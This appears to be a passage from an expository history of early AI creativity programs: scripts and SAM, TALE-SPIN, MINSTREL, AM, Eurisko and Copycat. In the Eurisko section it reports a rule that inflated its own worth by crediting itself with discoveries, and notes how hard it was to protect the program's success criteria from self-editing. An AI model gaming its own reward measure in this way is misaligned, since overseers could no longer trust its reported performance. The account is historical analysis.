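| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
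| Scene 1: entering | The customer goes in, chooses a table and sits down |
| Scene 2: ordering | The customer reads the menu and orders, and the cook prepares the food |
| Scene 3: eating | The waitress brings the food and the customer eats it |
| Scene 4: exiting | The waitress brings the bill, and the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry, and the owner has more money |

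The roles and props in a script are terminals, with markers and defaults. For example, whoever serves the food must be a living person, can be a man or a woman, and is presumably wearing ordinary clothes.

Suppose that in a story John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The mention of the restaurant calls up the script, and John takes the role of the customer. His order matches an action in the second scene, so lasagna fills the food terminal. Paying and leaving match actions in the fourth scene. The script supplies everything in between by default: the cook made the lasagna, the waitress brought it, and John ate it. If John later has tomato stains on his shirt, the reader can guess that they came from the lasagna.

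SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, had one part that translated each sentence into Schank's notation for basic acts, another that kept track of people and things, and a third that matched the result against a script. In one story, John orders a hot dog, but there are none. He orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he leaves. When asked whether John had sat down, SAM answered "Probably." It also concluded that he hadn't paid, because the burnt hamburger had made him angry, though neither payment nor anger appears in the story. SAM could infer this because the script included a path for customers who leave without paying for bad food.

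That path shows how a script differs from a frame-system. Someone walking round Minsky's cube can go left, go right or turn back, and each movement leads to another frame. In a script, the author fixes the order of events in advance, along with any permitted detours. The scenes share terminals, so John remains the customer throughout, but he cannot eat before the cook has prepared the food. The fixed order allows SAM to fill the gap between ordering and paying. Because the order is fixed, a hamburger bar, where customers pay before they eat, needs its own version of the script, which Schank and Abelson called a track.

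Bower and colleagues admired the theory but listed several problems with it. A story may seem to be about a meal and turn out to be about a political fund-raising banquet, so a program must be able to drop one script for another and reinterpret what it has already read. People also follow several scripts at once, whereas SAM handled one at a time. Two businessmen on a train, for example, might have dinner, play chess and negotiate a contract, and the seller might lose the chess game on purpose to help the deal. No one had specified how a person learns a new script from experience, a gap that Bartlett and Minsky had also left.

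### What people remember of a visit to the doctor

Bower and colleagues first tested whether people share scripts. They asked 33 Stanford students to list about twenty things people do when they go to a restaurant. Of the 730 actions listed, only four came from just one student. In another test, 30 students divided ten stories into parts wherever it seemed natural, and they largely agreed on where the scenes began and ended.

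The main experiments tested memory. Eighteen students each read 18 stories, about eight lines long, based on nine scripts. Each student read one story for some scripts and two or three for others, so someone who read about John's visit to the doctor might also read about Bill's visit to the dentist. Each story left out most of the actions in its script. After 20 minutes of other work, the students wrote down each story as accurately as they could.

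| Stories read from the same script | Stated actions recalled per story | Unstated script actions "recalled" per story | Unstated actions as a share of everything recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.03 | 0.80 | 19% |
| Two | 2.27 | 1.26 | 31% |
| Three | 2.56 | 1.16 | 28% |

So about a fifth to a third of what people "remembered" was script actions they had never read. But when they read one story per script, they still recalled about 38% of the stated actions and only about 7% of the unstated ones, assuming, as Bower and colleagues did, that each script had about twelve unstated actions.

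A similar experiment asked 45 students to rate from 1 to 7 how sure they were that they had read particular sentences. Stated actions scored about 5.5 and false statements about 1.8. Unstated script actions scored 3.9 when the student had read one story from the script and 4.8 when the student had read three. Some students may have confused John with Bill, but this can't explain every case. Reading that a dental hygienist X-rayed Bill's teeth made students more likely to believe they had read that a nurse checked John's blood pressure. These actions have little in common except their place in the script, where an assistant examines the patient first. Bower and colleagues warned that they had noticed this pattern only afterwards and had not balanced the materials to test it.

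The mix-ups between stories also bear on how memory stores a filled-in frame. If the reader made a complete copy of the script for each story, with defaults in the gaps, she would confuse what she had read with what she had assumed. But the copies for John and Bill would be separate, so reading about Bill should not affect her memory of John. Bower and colleagues therefore preferred a model in which she records only the stated actions for each story and also leaves a trace on the general script, which all the stories share. A strong trace on "checks in with the receptionist" later feels like a memory of John doing so. *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities* reports two experiments that are consistent with this model. People could not tell whether a passage had included the most typical actions, but they did better with unusual ones.

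General knowledge about doctors might produce these errors even without a fixed order of events, so the team tested order separately. Twelve students studied lists of 12 actions and then tried to put shuffled cards back into the order they had studied. In lists based on scripts with a natural order, such as going to a movie, some actions were out of place. The students put 50% of the correctly placed actions back in exactly the right position, but only 18% of the misplaced ones. For events without a natural order, such as a parade, the figure was 30%. On average, the students moved the misplaced actions about 48% of the way back to their usual positions. An earlier version of the experiment had failed because it scrambled whole lists, and the students remembered this and put the cards in a mixed-up order again.

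Evidence that people step through a script as they read was weaker. Students took 2.60 seconds to read a sentence when the previous one described the action just before it in the script, and 2.73 seconds when the story had skipped one action. When the story had skipped two actions, they took 2.68 seconds, so skipping a second action didn't lengthen the delay.

In the last experiment, Bower and colleagues added interruptions to routine stories, such as a menu in French that the customer can't read, and irrelevant details, such as the style of print. Twenty-four students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the script actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. Bower and colleagues thought readers take the interruption to be the point of the story. A program that follows a script perfectly will therefore write dull stories, so a storyteller needs something to go wrong.

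### A bear looking for honey

According to the handbook survey *Story Generator Algorithms*, an early program that wrote murder mysteries used a fixed sequence of scenes, and its stories differed only in who killed whom, with what, why, and who found out. In his program TALE-SPIN (1977), James Meehan, a student of Schank's, instead gave the characters goals, and the story came from their attempts to reach them.

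He took the idea from the other half of Schank and Abelson's theory. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they acknowledged that nobody could write a script for every situation, so people must also have general knowledge of how to get what they want. TALE-SPIN stored this knowledge as methods for reaching common goals, each with conditions. A character who wants to be near something can go to it, have it come to him, or get someone to bring it. The second method requires the thing to be animate, so a bear never considers persuading a jar of honey to come to him.

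In one story, Joe Bear is hungry. The program chooses honey, a food that bears eat, and gives Joe the goal of having some. He doesn't know where to find any, and one method of finding out is to ask a friend. He thinks of Irving Bird as a friend, so he walks to Irving's tree and asks.

At this point TALE-SPIN stops and lets the reader decide whether Irving agrees. If the reader says no, Joe tries to persuade him another way, by offering to bring him a worm. In one run, Irving accepts the worm and then breaks his promise, so Joe threatens to hit him, and Irving tells him about the beehive. The program also records what each character thinks of the other, on scales for competition, dominance and familiarity. Dehn (1981) explained in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* that Joe will ask outright for a favour if he believes Irving is his friend, but will feel he has to offer something in return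 if the relationship is cooler.

TALE-SPIN adds to its world as the story needs it. When Joe first needs honey, the program creates a beehive, a tree to hold it and a bee who owns the honey, and the bee then becomes another obstacle. In *EP 5.2*, the digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin (2008) describes three ways of running the program. Two let the reader decide features of the world, and the third sets up the world beforehand so that a particular story will follow, which makes much of the plot Meehan's.

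Some of the program's best-known stories are failures that Meehan collected while developing it. They helped him find knowledge so obvious to people that he hadn't thought to include it.

| What happened in the story | What the program lacked |
|---|---|
| Irving tells Joe about a beehive in an oak tree, and Joe threatens to hit him unless he reveals where some honey is | The knowledge that a beehive is a place to find honey |
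| Joe goes to the tree and eats the beehive | The difference between food and what contains it |
| Henry Ant falls into a river next to his friend Bill Bird and drowns, while Bill does nothing | The assumption that characters notice what happens near them |
| Joe offers Irving a worm in return for telling him where to find a worm, again and again | A check for goals that a character is already pursuing |

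In another version of the ant's story, gravity drowns. The program represented Henry's fall as an action by gravity, which pulled him into the river. This put gravity in the river too, and it had no wings or nearby friend to get it out.

Meehan could fix each of these by adding a fact or a rule, but a failure based on Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow was different. In the fable, the fox flatters the crow into singing so that it drops its cheese. In TALE-SPIN's version, the crow notices that it is holding some cheese, becomes hungry and eats it. The crow's reasoning is sound, but the story ends before the fox can do anything. Meehan could prevent this by making sure the crow wasn't hungry at the start, but he was then acting as the storyteller, because no character wants the plot to be interesting. Dehn, who also worked at Yale, concluded that a story program should model an author's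 purposes as well as the characters'.

### Three ways for a knight to die

In 1993, Scott Turner, at the University of California, Los Angeles, completed MINSTREL, a program that told stories about King Arthur's knights and modeled an author's goals. It started from a theme, a template Turner had written for a story with a moral, and had plans for adding things such as foreshadowing and for keeping events consistent. It filled in scenes using case-based reasoning, which solves a problem by retrieving a similar one and adapting its solution.

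This kind of reasoning has difficulty when nothing similar is in memory. In *A Case-Based Model of Creativity*, Scott Turner (1991) describes how his seven-year-old niece got round this problem. She spilled some milk, found no towels in the kitchen, and fetched a kitten from next door, which lapped up the milk. Turner thought she had used old knowledge in a new way because her usual plan had failed. His program MINSTREL does something similar with two-part rules. One part changes the problem so that memory may contain an answer, and the other changes that answer to fit the original problem.

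In a worked example, MINSTREL has to invent a scene in which a knight kills himself, and its memory holds only two episodes. In one, a knight kills a troll with his sword and accidentally injures himself. In the other, a lady of the court drinks a potion to make herself ill. Neither is a suicide, so ordinary recall fails.

In its simplest invention, the program relaxes one condition. When it needs a knight who kills himself, it looks for a knight who kills something and finds the fight with the troll. It then replaces the troll with the knight, so that the knight kills himself with his sword.

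Another invention needs two changes, one inside the other.

| Step | What MINSTREL has |
|---|---|
| Original problem | A knight kills himself |
| Replace death with a similar outcome | A knight injures himself on purpose (no match in memory) |
| Relax the condition that he is a knight | Someone injures herself on purpose (matches the lady and the potion) |
| Restore the knight | A knight drinks a potion and makes himself ill |
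| Restore death | A knight drinks a potion and kills himself |

MINSTREL has now invented poison, which was in neither episode. For the third method, it changes "on purpose" to "by accident" and death to injury, and finds the episode in which the knight hurt himself fighting the troll. When it reverses both changes, the knight deliberately loses a fight to die.

In Minsky's terms, each episode is a frame with terminals for the actor, the action, its object, the result and whether it was intended. MINSTREL loosens a marker, retrieves a frame that now fits, and tightens the marker again. Minsky gave no general method for finding the right repair when a frame made from old ones doesn't fit. MINSTREL finds the repair easily because the rule that introduced the mismatch also contains the instruction for undoing it.

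Some of the rules draw on less similar stories. To create a scene in which a knight meets a princess by accident, MINSTREL searched its modern stories and found one in which a man walking his dog runs into an old friend. In the new scene, Lancelot's horse carries him into the woods, where he finds a lady picking berries. The horse takes the dog's role, much as the dog in Minsky's hunting joke took the role of something to throw.

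MINSTREL relied on a lot of handwork. In 1991 it had 29 rules of this kind, 28 storytelling plans and about ten scenes in memory. Wardrip-Fruin (2006), in *Turner’s Minstrel, part 2*, counted 27,000 lines of code in the finished program and its tools, which produced about ten stories of half a page to a page. He compared it to a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate device for a simple job. He also wondered why a storytelling program would be given so few stories to learn from, and suspected that more would have made it go wrong more often.

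### Rebuilding MINSTREL

By the time other researchers wanted to test this suspicion, nobody had a working copy of Minstrel. A team including Tearse, Mawhorter and Wardrip-Fruin rebuilt it from Turner's dissertation as Minstrel Remixed, which they described in 2012 in *Lessons Learned From a Rational Reconstruction of Minstrel*.

Turner had reported that 88% of MINSTREL's searches found a suitable scene in memory without any change to the problem, so only about one in eight needed the creative method. Turner's library was no longer available, so the rebuilders wrote their own, which at first didn't match the story templates closely enough. They concluded that the original program had depended on a carefully prepared library.

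Once MINSTREL had used a solution twice, it also marked that solution as boring and never used it again. Turner found that this produced questionable scenes after five stories, and by the sixth the program had exhausted its memory. The rebuilders compared his method with a modified one in which boredom wears off over time and the program chooses drastic changes less often. Each version wrote a batch of stories from a single template, in which one character tries to kill another and dies by accident, and a third takes revenge.

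| | Turner's method, rebuilt | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 490 | 503 |
| Found a match directly | 59% | 72.2% |
| Found a match after changing the problem | 22.2% | 24.5% |
| Failed | 18.7% | 3.4% |
| Average number of changes, when any were necessary | 2.38 | 1.39 |

Tearse and colleagues took this as evidence that Turner's model of creativity is more flexible than his program was. Their modified program fails less often when its library is poorer, but they attributed most of the improvement to the new boredom rule, which lets it reuse old scenes. They accepted that many of its results were minor variations on the library, with an occasional more creative one. The program produced no English, so they had to judge its stories from diagrams of events. In later work, they found that the original design worked only when the library, templates and search method all suited one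 another.

### The troll and the needle

The number of changes between the original problem and the remembered episode that answers it roughly measures how far MINSTREL departs from what it remembers. Turner allowed at most three. Each change discards part of the problem, so with more changes there is less to ensure that the answer makes sense. Tearse and colleagues gave the example of a search for a knight who fights something. If the program drops the requirement for a knight and then the requirement for fighting, it may find a princess eating a berry and, after restoring both requirements, produce a knight fighting a berry.

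But counting changes doesn't separate good inventions from bad ones. In a comparison of several storytelling programs, Rafael Pérez y Pérez and Mike Sharples imagined a knight who pricks himself while mending his socks. If MINSTREL needed another suicide, it could search for a knight who accidentally injures himself, find this scene, and have the next knight sew in order to die. The same changes turned the fight with the troll into a suicide, and that scene is plausible and even rather sad. The difference is that trolls are dangerous and needles hardly ever are. Turner's rule ignores this, because it assumes that anything that harms a person slightly could also kill. The rule was useful, since it also led the program to the idea of poison, but it needs an exception for needles, much like one of Minsky's censors.

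The finished program made similar mistakes in its stories. In one, a knight kills and eats a princess because MINSTREL had adapted a dragon's plan. In another, written after Turner added a theme about pride, a knight called Grunfeld ignores a warning and fights a dragon, but the story attributes his wound to a fight with a knight. Turner corrected the rule that caused this error, but Wardrip-Fruin expected any new material to bring new errors of this sort.

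Readers of his article disagreed about how serious this was. Sean Barrett argued that even the good scenes depend on the audience, since people see a despairing knight riding out to die where the program has only switched an accident to an intention. Another reader replied that the switch is a piece of knowledge, and that the program mainly needed more knowledge and a way to judge what is believable. *Experimental Results from a Rational Reconstruction of MINSTREL* (Tearse, Mawhorter and colleagues, 2011) measured sense separately from variety by counting sensible and nonsensical results. A program can produce variety by loosening conditions, but to tell sense from nonsense it has to know things like how much harm a needle can do, which language models can now learn from text.

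## AM and Eurisko: discovery by editing frames

Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford University in the 1970s. It started with frames for simple mathematical ideas and made more by altering and combining them, while a large set of rules steered it towards the most promising ones. Unlike MINSTREL, which invented scenes using a moral, characters and stories supplied by a person, AM had no theme to illustrate or problem to solve. This makes it the most direct early test of whether frames can produce new ideas. Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes the program and includes long records of its runs.

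### Concepts, tasks and rules

AM stores each mathematical idea as a frame with about 25 slots. Lenat called the ideas concepts and the slots facets. This is a shortened version of AM's frame for prime numbers.

| Facet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A number with exactly two divisors |
| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Things that just fail to be examples | 0, 1 |
| Generalisations | Numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors |
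| Specialisations | Odd primes; pairs of primes that differ by two |
| Conjectures | Unique factorisation; Goldbach's conjecture |
| Analogies | Numbers with unusually many divisors |
| Worth | 800 (out of 1,000) |

AM begins with 115 concepts, such as set, list, equality and the union of two sets, and most of their facets are empty. Lenat chose ideas that a four-year-old might have, so the program starts without numbers, arithmetic or any notion of proof. A run reaches about 300 concepts before the computer runs out of time or memory.

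At any moment the program could work on thousands of empty facets, and each takes ten or twenty seconds, so it can only ever fill a few of them. AM therefore keeps an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority, and always does the top one next. Every task carries reasons. For example, the task of finding examples of sets might have three:

- AM has no examples of sets yet (value 100).
- An earlier task, finding examples of the union of two sets, failed because there were no sets to try it on (value 100).
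- AM has just been working on union (value 200).

AM combines the values of the reasons by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so two reasons worth 100 each count as about 141. It multiplies the result by a weighted average of the worth of the action, the facet and the concept, with the concept given half the weight. The final number also determines how much time and memory the task gets.

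The tasks come from rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics. The thesis lists 242 of them. Some fill in facets, check entries, or judge how interesting a concept is, and others suggest tasks. For instance, if a concept has very few examples, one rule suggests looking for a more general concept. Each rule is attached to the most general concept it applies to. When a task concerns sets, AM collects the rules attached to sets, then those for structures of any kind, and so on up to a concept named Anything. FRL's slots inherited values and procedures in much the same way.

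### From divisors to primes

In the session that Lenat explained most fully, AM has already produced numbers and multiplication. By reversing multiplication, it has found the divisors of a number, the whole numbers that divide it exactly. The divisors of 6, for example, are 1, 2, 3 and 6. AM next discovers the primes.

1. AM works out the divisors of many numbers, because the concept is new and has no examples.
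2. This triggers a rule about operations of any kind. If an operation has many known results and some of them are extreme, AM should create a concept for the things that lead to each extreme result. The result here is a set of divisors, and very small sets count as extreme.
3. AM creates concepts for numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. It finds no examples of the first and only the number 1 for the second. It finds 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three.
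4. To look for a pattern in the last group, AM takes one member, 49, and checks which other concepts it is an example of. It is an odd number and a perfect square. AM tests both properties on the other ten numbers, and only "perfect square" survives.
5. This unexpected link becomes the reason for a new task, taking the square roots of those numbers. Every root has exactly two divisors. AM also tests the converse, and every number with two divisors that it tries has a square with three.
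6. AM puts the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raises the interest score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600.

The person watching then told the program to call them "Primes". The pattern is easy to prove, since the square of a prime *p* has only the divisors 1, *p* and *p* × *p*, but AM can't prove anything, so it relies on examples.

In Minsky's terms, AM turned a value into a marker. "A set with two members" had been one possible value for the result terminal of the divisors frame, and it became the condition that every example of the new frame must meet. The rule that did this is not specific to numbers. When AM applied it to the intersection of two sets, the extreme result was the empty set, and the new concept was pairs of sets with no member in common. Lenat excluded rules that could help in only one situation, because they would be hidden descriptions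 of the discovery he wanted.

The same rule also leaves a note in each new frame, and one of these notes explains why AM seemed to have mathematical taste. AM considered all the ways of writing a number as a product. For example, 12 can be written as 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 3. For every number it tried, exactly one of the ways used only primes, and AM reported that this conjecture might be very useful. Mathematicians know it as the unique factorisation theorem. Later AM found that every even number above 2 that it tried was the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, and AM reported that it would be "cute but useless". According to the note in the primes frame, conjectures connecting primes with division or multiplication would be natural and useful. That covers unique factorisation but not Goldbach's conjecture, which involves addition.

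### Two dozen good ideas and sixty bad ones

AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat thought a mathematician might reasonably have considered about 130 of them, and he judged about two dozen of these significant. Nearly all the significant ones were well known, such as addition, multiplication, square roots and primes. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". They included the set of even primes, whose only member is 2, and an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third. AM also had a concept for composing two operations, which applies one to the result of the other. It composed this concept with itself, then composed the result with itself, producing an operation that takes five other operations and has almost no use.

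AM distinguished good concepts from poor ones to some extent. It gave the poor ones much lower worth and spent an average of only 1.5 tasks on each, about half as many as on the good ones. But a lack of counterexamples could mislead it. In one run it looked for products that are perfect squares and found only a few, all of them products of numbers that were themselves squares. It therefore treated the two conditions as equivalent, although 2 × 8 is 16 and neither 2 nor 8 is a square. Lenat wrote that the mistake did no harm. He counted two moments of great insight in AM's work and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

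Both insights started with concepts that Lenat had thought uninteresting. One was numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. The number 12, for example, has six divisors, and no number below it has more than four. Lenat "knew" that primes, which have only two, were far more valuable. AM kept working on the numbers with many divisors and found a regularity in how they factor into primes, and Lenat then worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. The concept was not new, but this is still the best evidence that AM could find ideas its author had not built into it. Lenat pointed out that he might have unknowingly written rules that led to an idea he already knew, but he had not known this one.

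The other insight is weaker. AM found that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees, counting 0 and 1 as primes. This is little more than Goldbach's conjecture for small numbers, stated in degrees.

AM does well on Boden's test, which is whether an idea is new to whoever has it, because nobody had given the program a frame for primes. McCarthy's test is harder to apply because it depends on which ways of constructing a new element count as standard, and AM's rules could be seen as a list of standard ways.

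### Why AM ran dry

Lenat altered AM to see which parts mattered. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, the results were noticeably poorer, but AM did not fail completely. When he made it alternate between the best task on the agenda and a random one, it took about twice as long and no longer seemed rational to a person watching. The rules that propose tasks therefore matter more than the numbers that rank them, since even a random task is on the agenda because some rule recommended it. Some of the starting concepts also mattered a great deal, and without equality AM never reached numbers.

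He also gave AM about twenty concepts from plane geometry, such as point, line and angle, but no new rules. AM still produced the ideas of congruent and similar triangles, so its rules evidently applied to more than numbers. It also repeatedly reached, by different routes, a relation with no common name, in which two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite it are parallel.

But AM did worse the further it got from its starting concepts. It never mastered remainders or the greatest common divisor, so its number theory stalled. It also defined raising to a power, but found no obvious properties and stopped exploring it. Lenat blamed a shortage of rules more than a lack of time or memory. Almost three quarters of the rules belonged to the most general tenth of the starting concepts. A new concept such as "prime" inherited those but got hardly any of its own, so AM was studying numbers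 with rules about objects in general. A number theorist would have a rule such as "see what remainders these numbers leave", but AM hadn't been given one and couldn't devise it.

He saw two reasons why it couldn't. Good rules are mostly "compiled hindsight", which is hard to have before working in a field. He had also written the rules in a way that kept AM from editing them. A concept was a set of labelled facets that rules could read and change, but a rule was a piece of program code with no fixed form.

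### Eurisko and the space fleets

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed AM's failure on its inability to discover new heuristics and described a successor meant to discover them. Eurisko represents rules as frames, as it does other concepts, with slots for the conditions under which a rule applies, its actions, its worth, and its record of successes and failures. One rule is that if something usually fails but occasionally does well, Eurisko should make more specialised versions of it. This rule can therefore apply to other rules and even to itself. Minsky had wanted a mind that could improve its ways of thinking as well as its knowledge, and Eurisko was a specific mechanism for this.

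Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament for *Traveller*, a science fiction role-playing game, in which players designed a fleet of warships within a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat wrote the rules into Eurisko, which designed fleets, simulated battles between them and recorded what seemed to decide the outcome. One of its conclusions was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Its fleet had 96 small, slow ships when the limit was 100, while most opponents relied on a few large ones. Lenat won the 1981 tournament with it. According to *Eurisko lives*, a post on a *Traveller* forum, he won so easily that the organisers changed the rules for the next year. He won again under the new rules, then retired from the competition.

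Lenat contributed to Eurisko's victories by checking the results after every twelve hours or so of computing, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He estimated his own share of the win at about 60% and Eurisko's at 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. His estimate is a guess, since he didn't enter a fleet designed without the program or leave the program to work unattended. Eurisko proposed designs that experienced players had overlooked, and Lenat removed much of the nonsense. This fits well with Minsky's view that producing original ideas is easier than controlling them.

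Eurisko also had trouble judging its own rules. When it made a valuable discovery, it listed the rules responsible in the new concept's frame and raised their worth. One new rule quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Another new rule recommended deleting every rule that Eurisko had created, and fortunately it was one of the first deleted.

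The rule that took the credit had made a permitted edit, because the list of discoverers was an entry in a frame and Eurisko's rules existed to edit frames. Lenat found it hard to write a safeguard because the rules could edit that too, so he eventually barred them from editing a small part of the program. If a system can revise its own standard of success, changing the standard may be easier than meeting it. Minsky's B-brain would have the same weakness if the A-brain could alter it.

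### What the reader added

The British computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna tried to work out from the thesis how AM achieved its results, and could not. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), they called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In the introduction, which Partridge reprinted in 1990, they complained that researchers in the field tend to write a complicated program and a tidy account of how it works, and that the program's success then seems to prove the account, even if the two don't match.

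The AM program did not entirely match its description in Lenat's thesis. The thesis presents the rules for suggesting tasks as entries in the frames of particular concepts. In the program they were in one long list, and AM ran all of them whenever the best task on the agenda had too low a priority. Lenat agreed with this and several similar corrections. He had often combined a few rules into one piece of code, so the 242 rules were really about 150 pieces, some of them very large. He maintained that he had described the program's overall control correctly and that the complicated parts were inside the rules. This is a weak defence, because AM's power was supposed to come from its rules.

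The other problem is how much meaning a human reader supplies. Lenat acknowledged this in places. He said that he had touched up the wording of AM's output for clarity, and that AM could not interpret its own English reasons beyond checking whether two of them were identical. When he wrote that AM was "excited", he meant that the top task had a priority of at least 700 out of 1,000. The concept he presented as "numbers with two divisors" was called "Divisors-of-Inverse-of-Doubleton" inside the program until a person renamed it "Primes". AM recorded unique factorisation by narrowing the range of one operation, changing an entry to specify that the prime factorisations of a number form a set with one member, rather than just a set. Only a reader who knows number theory would recognise this change as a great theorem.

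The entry still matches the theorem, and AM had tested it on examples and ranked it highly. Names such as "Primes" are harmless if a program can use the concept whatever it is called, as AM did when it went from primes to factorisation. The help AM received is a more serious concern. The record of its best complete run shows that the user supplied efficient procedures for finding square roots, factors and divisors when AM's own were too slow. Without the divisor procedure, AM might not have found enough examples to detect a pattern in the number of divisors.

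Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's experiments were a start, but he acknowledged they were few and incomplete. He never removed the rules one by one to see which discoveries depended on them, because each test would have taken an hour or two of computer time.

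### Small changes to Lisp

Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, offered a better explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They argued that AM depended on a close fit between mathematics and Lisp, the language in which it stored its definitions. AM created many of its new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. In elementary mathematics, short Lisp programs often express important ideas, and a small change to one often gives another important idea.

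For example, AM arrived at numbers by modifying its test for whether two lists are equal, which compares them one element at a time. Few of the pairs AM tried were equal, which triggered a rule to generalize the test, and AM did so by deleting a condition.

| Version | When two lists pass the test | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both are empty, or their first elements are equal and the remaining parts pass the same test | The lists are equal |
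| Without the condition on the first elements | Both are empty, or neither is and the remaining parts pass the same test | The lists have the same length |
| Without the condition on the remaining parts | Both are empty, or their first elements are equal | The lists start with the same thing |

The second version, having the same length, is the basis of counting. AM next made a standard form for each length by replacing every element with the same symbol, T. A collection of three things becomes (T T T), which serves as the number 3. Arithmetic then follows almost immediately from operations on collections that AM already had. Joining (T T) and (T T T) gives (T T T T T), so joining collections becomes addition, and removing one element becomes subtracting one. Lenat said that AM's discovery of numbers surprised him, but his 115 starting concepts included the operation that finds these standard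 forms. He had supplied most of the parts, and AM needed few steps to combine them.

This explanation also accounts for Eurisko's difficulty with rules. A definition in AM was a few lines of code, so deleting a condition usually left something that made sense. A rule's code was much longer, and a random change to it almost always produced nonsense. According to Lenat and Brown, the problem eased when Lenat divided each rule into many small slots, each with a single purpose, so that a change to one slot had a good chance of producing another sensible rule. But he had to design these slots himself, and a new subject might need different ones.

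Lenat and Brown concede much of the critics' case by moving some of the credit from AM's rules to its notation. Their explanation is also more useful than a verdict on whether AM was creative. AM's new frames needed little of the repair Minsky had expected, because most small changes to its definitions gave something that worked, though it wasn't always interesting. With a notation where most changes give nonsense, a program needs either much better judgement or a person like Lenat to correct its results. The geometry experiment doesn't count against this explanation, because AM's geometric concepts were also short Lisp definitions.

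If the explanation is right, another program built on similar definitions should do about as well as AM. Kenneth Haase, an MIT student, wrote such a program, Cyrano, as a careful reworking of Eurisko. It started from operations on sets and also arrived at numbers and some arithmetic. But Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out", since no line of automated super-mathematicians had followed it. Lenat turned to Cyc, which he first intended as a source of common knowledge for Eurisko.

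### The lost programs

For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this against the programs, because he kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copies. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that a programmer known as White_Flame found the code in November 2023. In his thesis, Lenat had jokingly listed the files to take if readers wanted to "steal AM". White_Flame searched for those file names and found them in an archive of Stanford's old computers, where Lenat's files had been password-protected until his death that year. The archive also held files for Eurisko and *Traveller*. Another enthusiast then ran Eurisko on a modern revival of its version of Lisp, "with almost no changes".

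The recovery shows that Eurisko was a working program and that enough of it survives to run. Running it does not confirm the *Traveller* results or Lenat's account of how the rules improved, and the announcement reports no attempt to reproduce either. But anyone can now read the code and compare it with Lenat's account, whereas Ritchie and Hanna had to infer what AM's rules did from their descriptions in English.

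It could also settle why AM stopped making progress. According to white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the original computer had 256,000 words of main memory, a little over a megabyte, and Lisp itself took up more than half. Lenat believed that AM stopped mainly because it lacked suitable rules. If he was right, the old program would produce little more of value on a computer with thousands of times the memory.

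## Copycat: analogies made by revising a description

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, started the Copycat project in 1983. He and his student Melanie Mitchell wanted to study how a person who has described a situation one way comes to describe it another way. They chose to work with short strings of letters, a much smaller subject than all of elementary mathematics, which Lenat gave AM to explore. Copycat solves puzzles such as this one: if abc changes to abd, how would you change ijk in the same way?

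Almost everyone answers ijl. They take the change to be "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", the next letter of the alphabet, and do the same to ijk. One could also replace the rightmost letter by d, which gives ijd, or replace every c by d, which leaves ijk unchanged. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, report that people seldom suggest these answers and find them less convincing when they do. Nobody can prove that ijl is right, though Mitchell joked that evolution would have eliminated anyone who truly preferred ijd.

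The same rule fits some other strings less well. Applied literally to iijjkk, it gives iijjkl, which splits a pair, so most people change both k's instead. They replace "letter" in the rule with "group of letters", a change Hofstadter and Mitchell call a slippage.

| abc becomes abd, so what does this become? | Literal answer | Answer after slippage | What slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| iijjkk | iijjkl | iijjll | Letter to group |
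| kji | kjj | lji | Rightmost to leftmost |
| kji | kjj | kjh | Successor to predecessor |
| xyz | None | wyz | First to last, rightmost to leftmost, successor to predecessor |

The last puzzle has no literal answer because z has no successor. Most people say xya, as if the alphabet were a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded that answer from Copycat because they wanted to study what happens when a first description fails. People also suggest xyd, xyy and xy. Some see that abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so they are mirror images. Then a corresponds to z, and c, the letter that changed, corresponds to x. Since c changed to the letter after it, x should change to the letter before it, which gives wyz. Many people who don't think of this answer still recognise it as an insight when they hear it.

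### Concepts, workspace, codelets and temperature

Copycat's permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call the Slipnet. It includes the letters, a few small numbers, and ideas such as "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links connect related concepts, and the shorter the link, the more easily one concept can replace the other.

These lengths change during a run. A concept becomes more active when the program finds an instance of it, and this activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and then fades. Some links are labelled with a concept, such as "opposite", which labels both the link between "rightmost" and "leftmost" and the link between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, both links shrink, so reversing one thing makes it easier to reverse others.

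Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave every concept a fixed depth, based on how hard it is to see directly in a string. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts stay active longer and resist slippage more, because good analogies usually preserve deep features and let superficial ones change.
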